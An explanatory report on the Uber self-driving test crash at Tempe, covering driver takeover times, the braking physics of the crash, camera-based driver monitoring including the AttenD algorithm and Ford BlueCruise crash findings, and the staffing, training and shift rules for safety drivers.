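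Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individuals may have taken much longer than their study's average, and that collisions are outliers. A system designed around an average of 2.72 seconds will give many drivers too little time. Martens and Zhang add that participants knew they were in an experiment, and that the comparison covered only the speed of takeovers, not their quality.

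### The seconds after a takeover

Drivers can still crash after taking control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes earlier work by Gruden and others in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing more to prevent a collision. It also reports that other researchers found some situations so difficult for drivers to control that they recommended stopping the car automatically, without asking the driver to take over. This would suit a finished car, but a prototype that has misinterpreted the road may not detect that it needs to stop.

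Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected video and vehicle data from 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 driver assistance. They reviewed the recordings and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was following the lane or another car and was not about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off.

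For those cases, they calculated the time to collision, which is how long it would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. In 78.5 percent of the cases, the minimum time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch to manual driving than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

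Some of this is unavoidable, because a car that is catching up with another keeps closing the gap until its brakes take effect, however well the driver reacts. The result shows that a driver often has the least room for error just after taking control, but it does not show that these drivers took over badly. Uber's tablet displayed its two icons during those same seconds.

### Takeovers without an alert

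Most of the takeover studies began with an alert, so they measured how quickly people respond to one. When the system fails without one, the driver may take a long time to notice anything wrong.

On real roads, drivers often start to intervene before the assistance switches off. Wang and Zhou found that they did so in 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering. This is partly because the driver's own braking or steering may switch the assistance off. The recordings contain no general starting point for measuring takeover time, since nobody knows when each driver first became concerned.

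Wang and Zhou suggest that drivers brake in response to looming, defined in their model as how fast the gap ahead is closing relative to the distance that remains. They used drivers' braking after takeovers to predict how a human would have driven just before them. The more looming the assistance allowed compared with this prediction, the more likely it was to disengage soon afterwards. This fits the idea that people take over when a car lets a gap close further than they would themselves, which they can notice only if they are looking at the road.

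*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020) studied silent steering failures in a controlled experiment. The researchers graded each failure by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. They tested a wide range of failures under ideal conditions and when participants had an extra mental load. They used the responses to simulate the outcomes of real failures.

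Such an experiment requires many repetitions, so participants know that the steering will keep failing. Zhang and colleagues found in a meta-analysis that people take over faster once they have experienced a takeover, so repeated trials probably show drivers close to their best. A steering failure also makes the car drift, which the driver can notice. Uber's SUV stayed in its lane at a steady speed, and the only sign of trouble was a woman in the road.

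The Volvo track experiments by Victor and colleagues were closer to that situation. An average takeover time cannot represent the 21 drivers who hit the obstacle, because they did not take over in time. In the 5-second condition of Gold and colleagues' experiment, four people who were driving by hand took an average of 1.23 seconds to respond to the accident without any alert. The average excludes one driver who had changed lanes before the accident came into view. Four people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the contrast suggests that deciding to overrule the car can take longer than seeing the hazard.

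### The time budget at Tempe

The time budget is the time between the moment a driver can see a hazard and the last moment at which action can prevent the crash. For Tempe, the NTSB gives the figures needed to calculate it. The SUV was travelling at 44 mph, or 64.5 feet per second, and police tests found that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road, or 29.6 feet per second squared. The rest of the calculation is simple physics and does not come from the NTSB's report:

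stopping time = speed / deceleration = 64.5 / 29.6 = about 2.2 seconds

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 64.5² / 59.2 = about 70 feet

At 44 mph, the SUV covered 70 feet in about 1.1 seconds. A driver who began full braking 1.1 seconds before the actual impact would therefore have stopped just short of Herzberg. Stopping would have taken twice that long, because a car that slows steadily to a stop covers half the distance it would have covered at its original speed.

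The NTSB set an earlier limit, stating that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site, or within 3.5 seconds of the moment the ADS first detected Herzberg. The NTSB appears to have calculated the 3.5 seconds by subtracting its full stopping time of 2.1 seconds from the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact. That would be right only if the braking car reached her at the same moment as a car that never slowed down.

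Calculating from distance gives a longer time limit for taking over. The SUV was about 243 feet from the point of impact when it left the curve. Stopping would take 70 feet, leaving 173 feet, which the SUV would cover in about 2.7 seconds.

| Starting point | Latest full braking, NTSB | Latest full braking, by distance |
|---|---|---|
| SUV leaves the curve | 1.9 s later | 2.7 s later |
| ADS first detects Herzberg | 3.5 s later | 4.3 s later |

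The calculation by distance assumes that the brakes reach full force immediately, but real brakes take a moment, and many people do not press the pedal as hard as they can. The NTSB's stricter limit may therefore be a useful safety margin, even if it came from the wrong subtraction. The extra time strengthens the agency's conclusion that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

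A driver who was watching the road and responded in 1.23 seconds, like the four manual drivers in Gold and colleagues' experiment, would have met either limit. A driver who needed an alert and had the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would have started braking almost exactly at the last moment, even if a perfect system had sounded the alert as the SUV left the curve.

In Volvo's simulation, the factory warning came 2.5 seconds before impact. With 1.1 seconds allowed for stopping, Vasquez would have had 1.4 seconds to start braking. Participants who had 5 seconds in Gold and colleagues' experiment needed an average of 2.06 seconds. If Vasquez had matched them, the SUV would have hit Herzberg at about 34 mph, unless its slower approach had given Herzberg time to move clear.

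Uber could have sounded its alert at the start of the one-second braking delay. Vasquez would then have had 1.2 seconds before the crash, and she would have had to start braking within a tenth of a second to stop in time. Omitting the earlier alert was a poor design choice, but including it would have made little difference that night.

The safety driver looked up about one second before impact. The same physics gives the speed at which the SUV would have reached Herzberg, depending on when full braking began.

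| Full braking begins | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| 1.1 s before impact | Stops just short |
| 1.0 s before | 13 mph |
| 0.75 s before | 25 mph |
| 0.5 s before | 32 mph |
| 0.25 s before | 39 mph |

If the operator had braked fully the instant she looked up, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 13 mph. With a reaction time of half a second, which would be very fast for someone who had been looking down for five seconds, the impact speed would have been 32 mph. The times of her glances are approximate, but an error of a few tenths of a second would not have left her enough time to see Herzberg, react and stop.

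## Cameras that monitor the safety driver

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to estimate whether the person in the driver's seat is paying attention, and warns them if they are not. Because it responds to the driver's behaviour rather than to hazards on the road, it can sound a warning even during a silent failure.

Most of the public evidence about these systems comes from production cars with Level 2 driver assistance, whose drivers, like safety drivers, have to supervise the whole time.

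### From sensor to warning

The simplest systems measure torque, the twisting force that a driver's hands put on the steering wheel. Others have a touch sensor in the rim. Neither kind shows where the driver is looking, and it takes very little effort to register on a torque sensor. During the trip that ended in a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes but detected torque for only 25 seconds, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Hand sensors would also have been a poor fit for Uber's test cars, because the rules required operators to hold both hands above the wheel without touching it.

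A camera gives more direct evidence. It usually works in infrared so that it can record the driver's face at night. Software finds the face in each image and estimates which way the head is pointing and, if the eyes are visible, the direction of gaze. Euro NCAP (2024), the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, uses the term "owl" movement for looking away mainly by turning the head. People can also look down with their eyes alone, and software that tracks only the head will miss this.

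| Sensor | Detects | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Force on the wheel | Where the driver is looking; hands that rest lightly on the wheel |
| Touch sensor | Contact with the rim | Where the driver is looking; hands held ready above the wheel |
| Camera, head only | A turned or lowered head | A look away with the eyes alone |
| Camera, head and eyes | The approximate direction of gaze | Objects outside the picture; whether the driver has understood the scene |

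The NTSB describes how the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E checks whether drivers are paying attention. The car's Level 2 system, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. While BlueCruise is on, a camera on top of the steering column monitors the driver's face. The software assigns the driver's gaze to one of several zones, such as the windshield, instruments, central screen, side windows or footwells, and classifies the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the windshield.

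If the driver looks at other zones for 5 straight seconds, the car displays a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the chime comes 3 seconds after the visual warning. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel. Finally, it brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop. The 5-second timer restarts whenever the software detects a look at the windshield, even one lasting 0.2 seconds.

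### The AttenD attention buffer

A timer that resets after every look at the road cannot detect a driver who keeps looking away for short periods. Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlstrom, of the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute, developed an algorithm called AttenD that accounts for these repeated glances. It keeps a buffer of at most 2 seconds, which represents how much recent information the driver has about the road. The buffer drains while the driver looks away and refills while the driver looks at the road. *A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding* (2023) explains that the system gives a warning when the buffer reaches zero.

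The buffer drains by one second for each second the driver looks away. It refills at the same rate, but only after a delay of 0.1 seconds, since the eyes need a moment to settle on the road. If *B* is the buffer at the start of a look, its value at the end is:

after looking away for *t* seconds: *B* − *t*, but never less than 0

after looking at the road for *t* seconds: *B* + (*t* − 0.1), but never more than 2

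AttenD also treats glances at the mirrors and speedometer separately, because drivers need to make them. NHTSA puts these glances in their own category, between glances at the road and glances unrelated to driving.

AttenD's rules can be applied to the glances recorded before a fatal crash. On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E with BlueCruise on was travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, when it hit a Honda that had stopped in its lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's monitoring system recorded its driver's gaze five times a second for the last 5 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB lists the glances. The buffer values below are calculated from AttenD's rules and assume that the buffer was full when the recording began.

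| Time before impact | Driver looks at | AttenD buffer at the end | Simple timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Central screen | 0.6 s | Reaches 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road | 0.9 s | Resets |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Central screen | Empty from 2.3 s before impact | Reaches 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road | 0.3 s | Resets |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Central screen | Empty again | Reaches 1.0 s |
| 0.2 s to impact | Road | 0.1 s | Resets |

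The simple timer never got beyond 1.6 of its 5 seconds, so the car gave no warning in this period. AttenD would have warned the driver 2.3 seconds before impact, probably too late to stop. If the Mach-E could brake as hard as Uber's SUV did in the police tests at Tempe, its driver would have had to brake fully about 1.9 seconds before the actual impact, leaving less than half a second to react.

However, the buffer was probably not full. Ford's system had warned the driver 8 seconds before the crash, after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. By then, AttenD's buffer would have been empty. If he had looked at the road for only one second between that warning and the start of the recording, the buffer would have held 0.9 seconds. AttenD would then have warned him 4.1 seconds before impact, leaving him a little over two seconds to start braking.

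### Two fatal crashes with the camera on

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. He later told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road". Ford's system also classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, throughout the last 5 seconds before the crash. But the NTSB calculates that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

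That estimate combines the 4 seconds in the gaze recording with the two long looks away that had triggered warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. The NTSB's report gives his total time looking at the road in the last 5 seconds as at most 0.4 seconds in one passage and 1 second in another. The 1-second figure must be right, because the six glances add up to 5 seconds only if it is.

No other system in the car made up for his inattention. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, because of concerns about false alarms. The automatic emergency braking was on but did not activate. Ford told investigators that it would not expect such a system to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake for it at high speed in the dark.

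Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, another Mach-E on BlueCruise was traveling at 72 mph when it hit two stopped cars in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The monitoring system recorded that the Ford's driver had looked at the windshield throughout the last 5 seconds before the crash, and it classified her, with high confidence, as attentive.

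A single image from the camera, taken 2 seconds before impact, cast doubt on this. The driver was upright with her eyes open, but she was holding a dark object at the top of the steering wheel, almost entirely outside the picture. Investigators had a man of similar height sit in another Mach-E in the same posture and hold a phone in the same place. When he looked directly at the phone, the software consistently recorded him as looking at the windshield. The camera sat on the steering column and faced the driver, so it could not capture anything between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

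The test involved one person in a parked car, and he was three inches taller than the driver. It shows only that she could have used a phone without getting a warning, though the NTSB considers it likely that she did. The NTSB also found that alcohol had impaired her and that cannabis may have made the impairment worse. Ford's monitoring system was not designed to detect impairment. It is therefore hard to say how much a better camera would have helped in Philadelphia.

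In San Antonio, the camera tracked the driver's gaze well enough for investigators to reconstruct each glance. The weakness was in the rule Ford applied to the data. A software change could correct that rule, but the blind spot in Philadelphia may require another camera.

The NTSB recommended that Ford change its systems in new vehicles to warn about repeated short looks away, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and time warnings so that drivers look back sooner. Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that it would seriously consider the recommendations, according to the local broadcaster KTVZ. Ford's statement does not contradict the NTSB's criticism that working equipment had allowed this much inattention.

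### Thresholds in current standards

Two seconds is a common benchmark for a single glance away from the road, and NHTSA's guidelines for in-vehicle screens recommend it as the maximum. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which longer glances at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Those drivers were steering for themselves, so the figure may differ for people who supervise automation.

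Euro NCAP's current criteria, as the NTSB summarises them, are more lenient than AttenD but stricter than Ford's timer. The last column of the table below, calculated from the rules, gives the largest share of the time that a driver who knew the rule could look away without ever getting a warning.

| Rule | One long look away | Repeated short looks | What restores the full allowance | Most time away without a warning |
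|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttenD | 2 s | Count towards the same 2 s | Up to 2.1 s looking at the road | About 49% |
| Euro NCAP | 3 s | 10 s in total within 30 s | A 2 s look at the road | About 59% |
| Ford Mach-E, 2022 | 5 s | Not counted | A 0.2 s look at the road | About 96% |

With Ford's timer, for example, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, look up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for the whole trip without a warning. Under Euro NCAP's criteria, looking away for 2.9 seconds and then at the road for 2 seconds would also avoid a warning. Drivers who hear a chime whenever they look away too long may learn by habit how long is allowed. Few will work it out deliberately, and nothing indicates that the San Antonio driver did.

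The same thresholds can be applied to the Tempe crash. Vasquez looked down for the last time about 6 seconds before impact. To stop short of Herzberg, she would have had to brake fully no later than about 1.1 seconds before impact.

- AttenD would have warned her no later than about 4 seconds before impact, leaving 2.9 seconds to start braking.
- A warning after 3 seconds, as Euro NCAP requires, would have left 1.9 seconds. If she had reacted in 2.06 seconds, like the average participant with 5 seconds' notice in Gold and colleagues' simulator, the SUV would have hit Herzberg at about 16 mph instead of 39.
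- Ford's 5-second timer would have gone off at about the moment she looked up anyway.

These figures rely on approximate glance times, and a safety driver might react faster or slower than Gold's participants. They still suggest that a difference of two or three seconds in the threshold could have determined whether Herzberg was hit at nearly full speed or not at all.

A camera might have helped more by warning the driver earlier in the trip. With a 3-second limit, it would have warned Vasquez during nearly all of the seven long looks down in the last three minutes. Someone at Uber could have acted on that pattern, but the company recorded video of its operators without reviewing it.

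Euro NCAP's limit on repeated short looks might have added little. Vasquez looked down for 34 percent of the time the SUV was moving, or about 10 seconds in every 30, right at the limit. But before the crash she looked down only about once every eight seconds, so she probably looked at the road for 2 seconds at a time often enough to keep resetting the count.

### Rules for production cars

None of these standards applies to test programmes. Euro NCAP rates cars that people can buy, and a manufacturer can ignore its criteria and accept a lower rating. Since July 2026, the European Union has required all new vehicles to have a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns about distraction, whether or not any automation is on.

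UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations body that sets vehicle rules for Europe and many other countries, governs the approval of driver assistance systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, describes proposed amendments that would strengthen the monitoring of disengaged drivers but also let cars do more by themselves. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) objects that the amendments would let cars overtake without the driver's confirmation and, on motorways, with the driver's hands off the wheel. A UNECE working party adopted the draft and sent it for a vote in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway welcomed the stricter monitoring but had reservations about the rest because it might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

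Norway's concern fits the evidence that people watch less as automation improves, and better monitoring may only make up for part of the loss.

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together. NHTSA told the NTSB in 2025 that SAE had shown no interest but that NHTSA could do the work alone. It presented early research results that November. In its 2026 report the NTSB called the need urgent and asked NHTSA to require monitoring systems in all new Level 2 cars. The reporter David Shepardson wrote that NTSB board member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership" on driver assistance.

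The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, began rating the safeguards in Level 2 systems in 2024. Its testers check how accurately a system tracks the driver's head and eyes, whether it detects a phone-shaped object in the driver's hand, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can defeat it. A good score relative to other systems offers limited reassurance. According to the NTSB, the IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems, but they disagreed about some of the vehicles they had both rated.

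### Do warnings change behaviour?

In *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms*, Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher (2009) tested two distraction warning systems in a small field trial on ordinary roads. Both algorithms showed potential for detecting distraction, but the warnings had no observed effect on the drivers' attention.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and participants drove the cars themselves. But in the Volvo track experiments by Victor and colleagues, where the car drove itself, reminders were associated with fewer long glances away.

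People may also come to treat frequent warnings as routine. The NTSB cites a 2025 study by Mueller and others of everyday driving with Level 2 systems that require hands on the wheel. On average, drivers got a first warning for taking their hands off every 3.2 miles, or about every three minutes at 60 mph. They may have put their hands back in response to the warnings, but they evidently did not keep them there.

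Owners' beliefs about their cars may matter more than the warnings. In a 2024 IIHS study of owners of three makes, which the NTSB also cites, the share comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent by make. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more things other than driving. These are self-reports, and people who like to use their phones at the wheel may prefer to believe it is safe.

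The NTSB concludes that directives and warnings have limited effect, and that designing automation to keep the driver involved works better. It cites research in which drivers stayed more engaged when they could share the steering with the car, though the car then held its lane less precisely. Test programmes cannot easily use shared steering, because developers need to see how the ADS drives without help. They have to rely more on monitoring the driver and on having someone else see the results.

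### Necessary looks away

A stricter threshold catches more distraction but also produces more nuisance warnings, which sound when the driver is doing nothing wrong. Nuisance warnings are a bigger problem for safety drivers in cities than for owners on highways. A safety driver should look left and right for traffic at a junction and check for cyclists while turning. A system that counts drivers as attentive only when they look through the windshield would treat some of these glances as distraction, and it would not warn a driver who stared straight ahead throughout the turn.

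*Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* presents early work on AttenD2.0, a successor to AttenD meant to solve this. It has several buffers, one for each place the driver needs to look. *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (2021) explains that the buffers for the road ahead and the mirrors are always present, while others are added when needed, for example when the driver must check the side at an on-ramp. Each buffer fills when the driver looks at its target and drains otherwise. If any buffer runs empty, the algorithm classifies the driver as inattentive.

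In what *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* calls the purpose-based approach, drivers count as attentive if they have collected the information they need in time. To judge this, a monitoring system needs data on the road layout, the traffic rules and what the driver intends to do. Self-driving test vehicles are unusually well equipped to provide this data because they carry detailed maps and a planned route. They also have a list of the objects their sensors have detected, but a system that relied on this list would not check whether the driver had looked at a pedestrian the sensors had missed.

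Even a perfect record of where a driver looks would not show what the driver has understood. The San Antonio driver's eyes were on the road for the last 0.2 seconds, and he told police that he saw only "a black thing". No gaze threshold, however strict, can detect a driver who watches a hazard and expects the car to deal with it, as some of Volvo's participants did.

### Privacy and records

Monitoring systems in production cars store little of the data they collect. Ford's module saved gaze data from only the 5 seconds before each crash and the one second after it, along with one picture of the driver. Ford also collects data from its cars over the air. Drivers must consent to this when they first activate BlueCruise, but can withdraw consent later without losing the feature. The company removes identifying details but can still link the data to an individual vehicle for an investigation.

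Short records protect owners' privacy but make it harder to find out what went wrong. Investigators could give only a range for how long the San Antonio driver had looked away, because the transmitted data did not show whether each warning came after 5 or 8 seconds.

An employer testing vehicles on public roads has a stronger case for recording whole shifts, because the driver is at work and the people outside the car have not agreed to be part of the test. Continuous video would let the company see whether a driver's attention is getting worse over weeks, which dashboard warnings cannot show.

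The company can also use the footage to punish drivers, which may affect what it learns. Some of the safety drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed in China already feared being fired over an accident. If every long glance away from the road counts against them, drivers have a reason to face the windshield even when they aren't paying attention, and little reason to admit that they are struggling to concentrate.

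## Staffing, training and rules for safety drivers

Uber filmed its operators before the Tempe crash, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The company also decided how many people sat in each car, how long they drove, whom it hired and what it taught them. These decisions largely determined how hard the operator's job was and what would happen if an operator stopped doing it.

### How Uber ran its tests before the crash

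When Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, each test vehicle carried two people while it drove itself. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The other, the "event tagger", sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the vehicle's path and noted anything unusual. Vasquez first trained as an event tagger. Uber combined the two jobs in September and October 2017, and on October 25 she began training as a sole operator. Uber told the NTSB that the new dashboard tablet made tagging simple enough for one person to do both jobs, and that the change let it run more test vehicles.

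The NTSB agreed that tagging had become simpler, but concluded that a sole operator had more to do than before and that Uber had removed a layer of protection when several others were already missing or weakened.

Uber's operators could drive for up to 10 hours. They had to take a break of 20 to 40 minutes after at most 4.5 hours of continuous driving, and Uber recommended a 20-minute break every 2.5 hours. Its only guidance on fatigue was a February 2018 memo in which it reminded supervisors that tired operators could go home without being disciplined.

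Uber said its managers spot-checked video from the cars, but infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber's policy called for dismissal, but it dismissed only nine and retrained the other nine. Because Uber recorded the violations but not the number of checks, nobody can tell whether managers caught most of the offenders or only a few.

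Regular checks would have taken little time. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for its 254 operators. Watching a random five-minute clip of every operator once a week would have meant about 21 hours of video, or 80 minutes per supervisor. If an operator used a phone on one shift in five, and any clip from such a shift revealed it, weekly checks would have had an 89 percent chance of catching that operator within ten weeks. Vasquez looked down so often before the crash that a short clip of that trip would have revealed the problem.

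Uber had no safety department. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager, so the same person was responsible for keeping the cars running and for judging the risks of doing so.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed on December 20, 2018, it had changed most of these arrangements.

| | Before the crash | From December 2018 |
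|---|---|---|
| People in the car | Two until autumn 2017, then one | Two |
| Tagging | The sole operator, from autumn 2017 | The person in the passenger seat |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours, with a break required after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break required after 2 |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of video | A chime after the driver looks away for several seconds, and a report to a supervisor |
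| Phone rule | Part of a policy booklet | A separate document that each operator signs |
| Drug tests | Sporadic | Before hiring and at random |
| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations | A separate safety department |

Uber also gave operators at least 30 hours of new training, including practice communicating with the second person in the car. Any employee could report a safety concern and ask the company to suspend testing.

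The NTSB judged that these changes began to address the company's failings, but it did not report whether the new crews watched the road more than the old ones. Uber also made these changes all at once and cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, so even a perfect safety record afterwards would not have shown which change helped.

### A second observer

If two observers each miss 20 percent of failures, they will both miss 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04) only if their lapses are independent. This means that the second observer is no more likely to miss a failure when the first has missed it.

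In a test car, the lapses probably coincide. Both people sit through the same dull hour, see the same run of good driving and look into the same darkness or glare. Suppose that one failure in five happens in bad conditions, when each person misses 80 percent of failures, and that each misses only 5 percent the rest of the time. Each person still misses 20 percent overall, but the share that both miss is:

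0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.13

The pair therefore miss 13 percent of failures, more than three times the 4 percent that independence would give. For two observers who each miss a share *p*, with a correlation *r* between their misses, the general formula is:

share missed by both = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both, if each misses 20% |
|---|---|
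| 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 (always the same misses) | 20% |

Each of the two people might also relax because the other is watching. If that raised each person's miss rate from 20 to 45 percent, the pair would together miss about 20 percent even if their lapses were independent, the same as one person working alone. The NTSB expected the opposite effect, describing the second operator partly as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities. It cited no experiment for this, but the idea is plausible in Vasquez's case. She would have had to stream a television programme in front of a colleague, who could have objected during the 26.5-second glance on the first lap.

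A passenger is less useful as a lookout in an emergency, because a spoken warning takes time. If the passenger needs one second to notice a hazard and speak, and the driver needs two more to react, the total delay is three seconds. According to the NTSB, a driver at Tempe had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve to stop in time. A passenger's warning would therefore probably have come too late to prevent the collision, though it could have reduced the impact speed.

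The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) recommends at least two people on board during early testing, with a clear division of labour and both free to raise any concern. It bans personal devices for both while the car is driving itself. A second person has more to record in early tests but may matter more in later ones, because early prototypes fail often enough to keep the driver alert. Uber decided at that later stage that it could do without a second person.

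### Shorter shifts and rotation

The consortium recommends a baseline of a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving. It advises companies to adjust this for the difficulty of the roads, the maturity of the system and how much rest the driver has had. It also wants a written limit on working hours but does not set one, because it found no definitive research on shift limits for safety drivers.

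Instead, it points to US federal limits for other transport jobs: eight or nine hours of flying for pilots, 10-hour shifts for air traffic controllers, 10 or 11 hours of driving for bus and truck drivers, and 12 hours for train crews. These are a poor guide to how long someone can watch a car drive itself. The rules for truck drivers would have allowed Uber's old limit of 10 hours. The vigilance decrement is usually complete well within an hour, so a two-hour stretch is more than long enough for it to occur in full.

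In laboratory studies, rests and even brief interruptions reduced the decline in attention, so breaks are one of the better-supported measures. The same evidence suggests that drivers should take them much more often than every two hours. Two trained drivers could swap seats every half hour, but a driver who tags events and watches the road between turns at the wheel is changing tasks more than resting.

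Shorter shifts would not have prevented the Tempe crash. Vasquez had been driving for about 45 minutes, so even Uber's later rules would not have required her to stop.

### Choosing drivers

Uber required its safety drivers to be at least 21 and to have one to three years of driving experience, depending on their age. It also set limits on past traffic violations. The consortium asks for three years of experience, no serious violations in the past three years, a drug test and a criminal background check.

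These criteria screen out dangerous drivers, but they are a poor measure of how well someone monitors a machine. Vasquez appears to have met Uber's criteria. Arizona's records list two speeding violations in the three years before she joined, and Uber allowed three minor ones.

The consortium also recommends interviews and questionnaires to find candidates who expect the system to fail. The link between trust and crashing in the Volvo track experiments weakly supports this, but the consortium presents no evidence that an interview can identify such people. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, so better selection alone is unlikely to prevent it.

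### Training on failures

The consortium recommends training drivers in stages. Trainees start in a classroom, then drive by hand on a closed course. Next, they supervise the automation on the course while actors perform scripted movements. Once trainees know how the system normally behaves, instructors introduce faults that require them to intervene. Trainees can practice the most dangerous scenarios in simulators. They supervise the car on public roads only after passing written and practical tests, and at first an experienced colleague accompanies them. They later repeat the fault exercises, because they rarely need those skills in normal testing.

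SAE International (2020) recommends pairing novices with experienced testers so the novices learn how to react in different situations. It also recommends that managers explain any update that changes how the vehicle performs.

Practice seems to help more than explanation. People take over from the car faster after they have done it once, whereas some of Volvo's participants hit the obstacle despite a course on the car's limits.

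Uber's trainees practiced handling obstacles on a closed course and had to pass written and driving tests. A mentor then accompanied them on public roads. This training may well have taught Vasquez how to avoid a pedestrian, but she could not use that skill while looking down.

Training also has to change as the system matures. Gardner Business Media's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers* reports SAE's view that early prototypes that need frequent intervention require different skills from more advanced ones. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium suggests frequent, unpredictable exercises that teach drivers to notice when their attention is drifting. This is a sensible aim, but exercises alone may not be enough, since simple practice does not seem to overcome complacency.

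### Planted test events

An employer can also stage events during a shift to see whether the driver notices them. Vigilance research suggests this should help because it makes signals less rare and lets the employer tell drivers how well they are doing. The evidence for both comes from laboratory tasks, so the effect on safety drivers is uncertain.

The consortium says companies should never deliberately introduce faults on public roads. A test event there would have to be harmless. For example, an employee could stand on the pavement holding a numbered board, and the driver would have to report the number aloud. This would show whether the driver was looking outside, but not whether the driver would overrule the car, which some of Volvo's participants failed to do. A closed course allows a more realistic test, but drivers there expect something to go wrong.

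A company would also need many staged events to learn much about one driver, since someone who misses 14 percent of events still has about a 5 percent chance of noticing 20 in a row. Combined results from all its drivers would be more informative, for instance for comparing one-hour and two-hour stretches at the wheel.

### Live supervision

Under Uber's new system, the chime prompts the driver to look up immediately, while the report lets a supervisor watch the video and decide whether to act. The report arrives too late to prevent an imminent crash, but it can reveal a habit of looking away before that habit leads to a crash, and it shows drivers that somebody checks.

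The consortium accepts either live warnings or a periodic review of recordings. It also says the monitoring technology should be mature, so that a company is not testing two unproven systems at once. Outside reviewers hired by Uber after the crash also recommended periodic unannounced checks, which could catch behaviour that a gaze monitor misses, such as drivers resting their hands in their laps.

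Uber told the NTSB that it used the reports for coaching. Coaching seems wise for ordinary lapses, but it cannot be the only response to a driver who watches television at the wheel.

### Standards and state rules

SAE International published the current edition of J3018, its standard for road tests, in December 2020. This edition incorporates material from the consortium's 2019 practice, and SAE upgraded it from an information report to a recommended practice. Neither document has legal force by itself. The consortium's references include the United Kingdom's 2019 code of practice for automated vehicle trials and guidance from Canada and Singapore.

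US states set their own conditions. The NTSB compared three of them in 2019.

| Document or state | Status | Attention | Training | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVSC practice, 2019 | Voluntary | Live warnings or review of recordings; no personal devices | Closed course with faults, then supervised road driving; regular re-evaluation | Written limit set by the company; 15-minute break every 2 hours as a baseline |
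| SAE J3018, 2020 | Voluntary | Draws on the AVSC practice | Also pairs novices with experienced testers | Draws on the AVSC practice |
| California, 2019 | Compulsory permit | Driver in control or actively monitoring | Specialised training | The NTSB mentions no limit |
| Pennsylvania, 2019 | Voluntary permit | Active monitoring; measures against inattention | Driving skills, hazard detection and how the system works | Measures against fatigue; the NTSB mentions no fixed limit |
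| Arizona, 2019 | No permit needed with a person on board | No special condition | No special condition | No special condition |

Pennsylvania's guidance, published four months after the Tempe crash and partly because of it, dealt most directly with staffing. For tests above 25 mph, a company needed either a second person in the front seat or enhanced training for a driver working alone. All the companies testing in the state in 2019 used two people, even Uber, which stayed at or below 25 mph.

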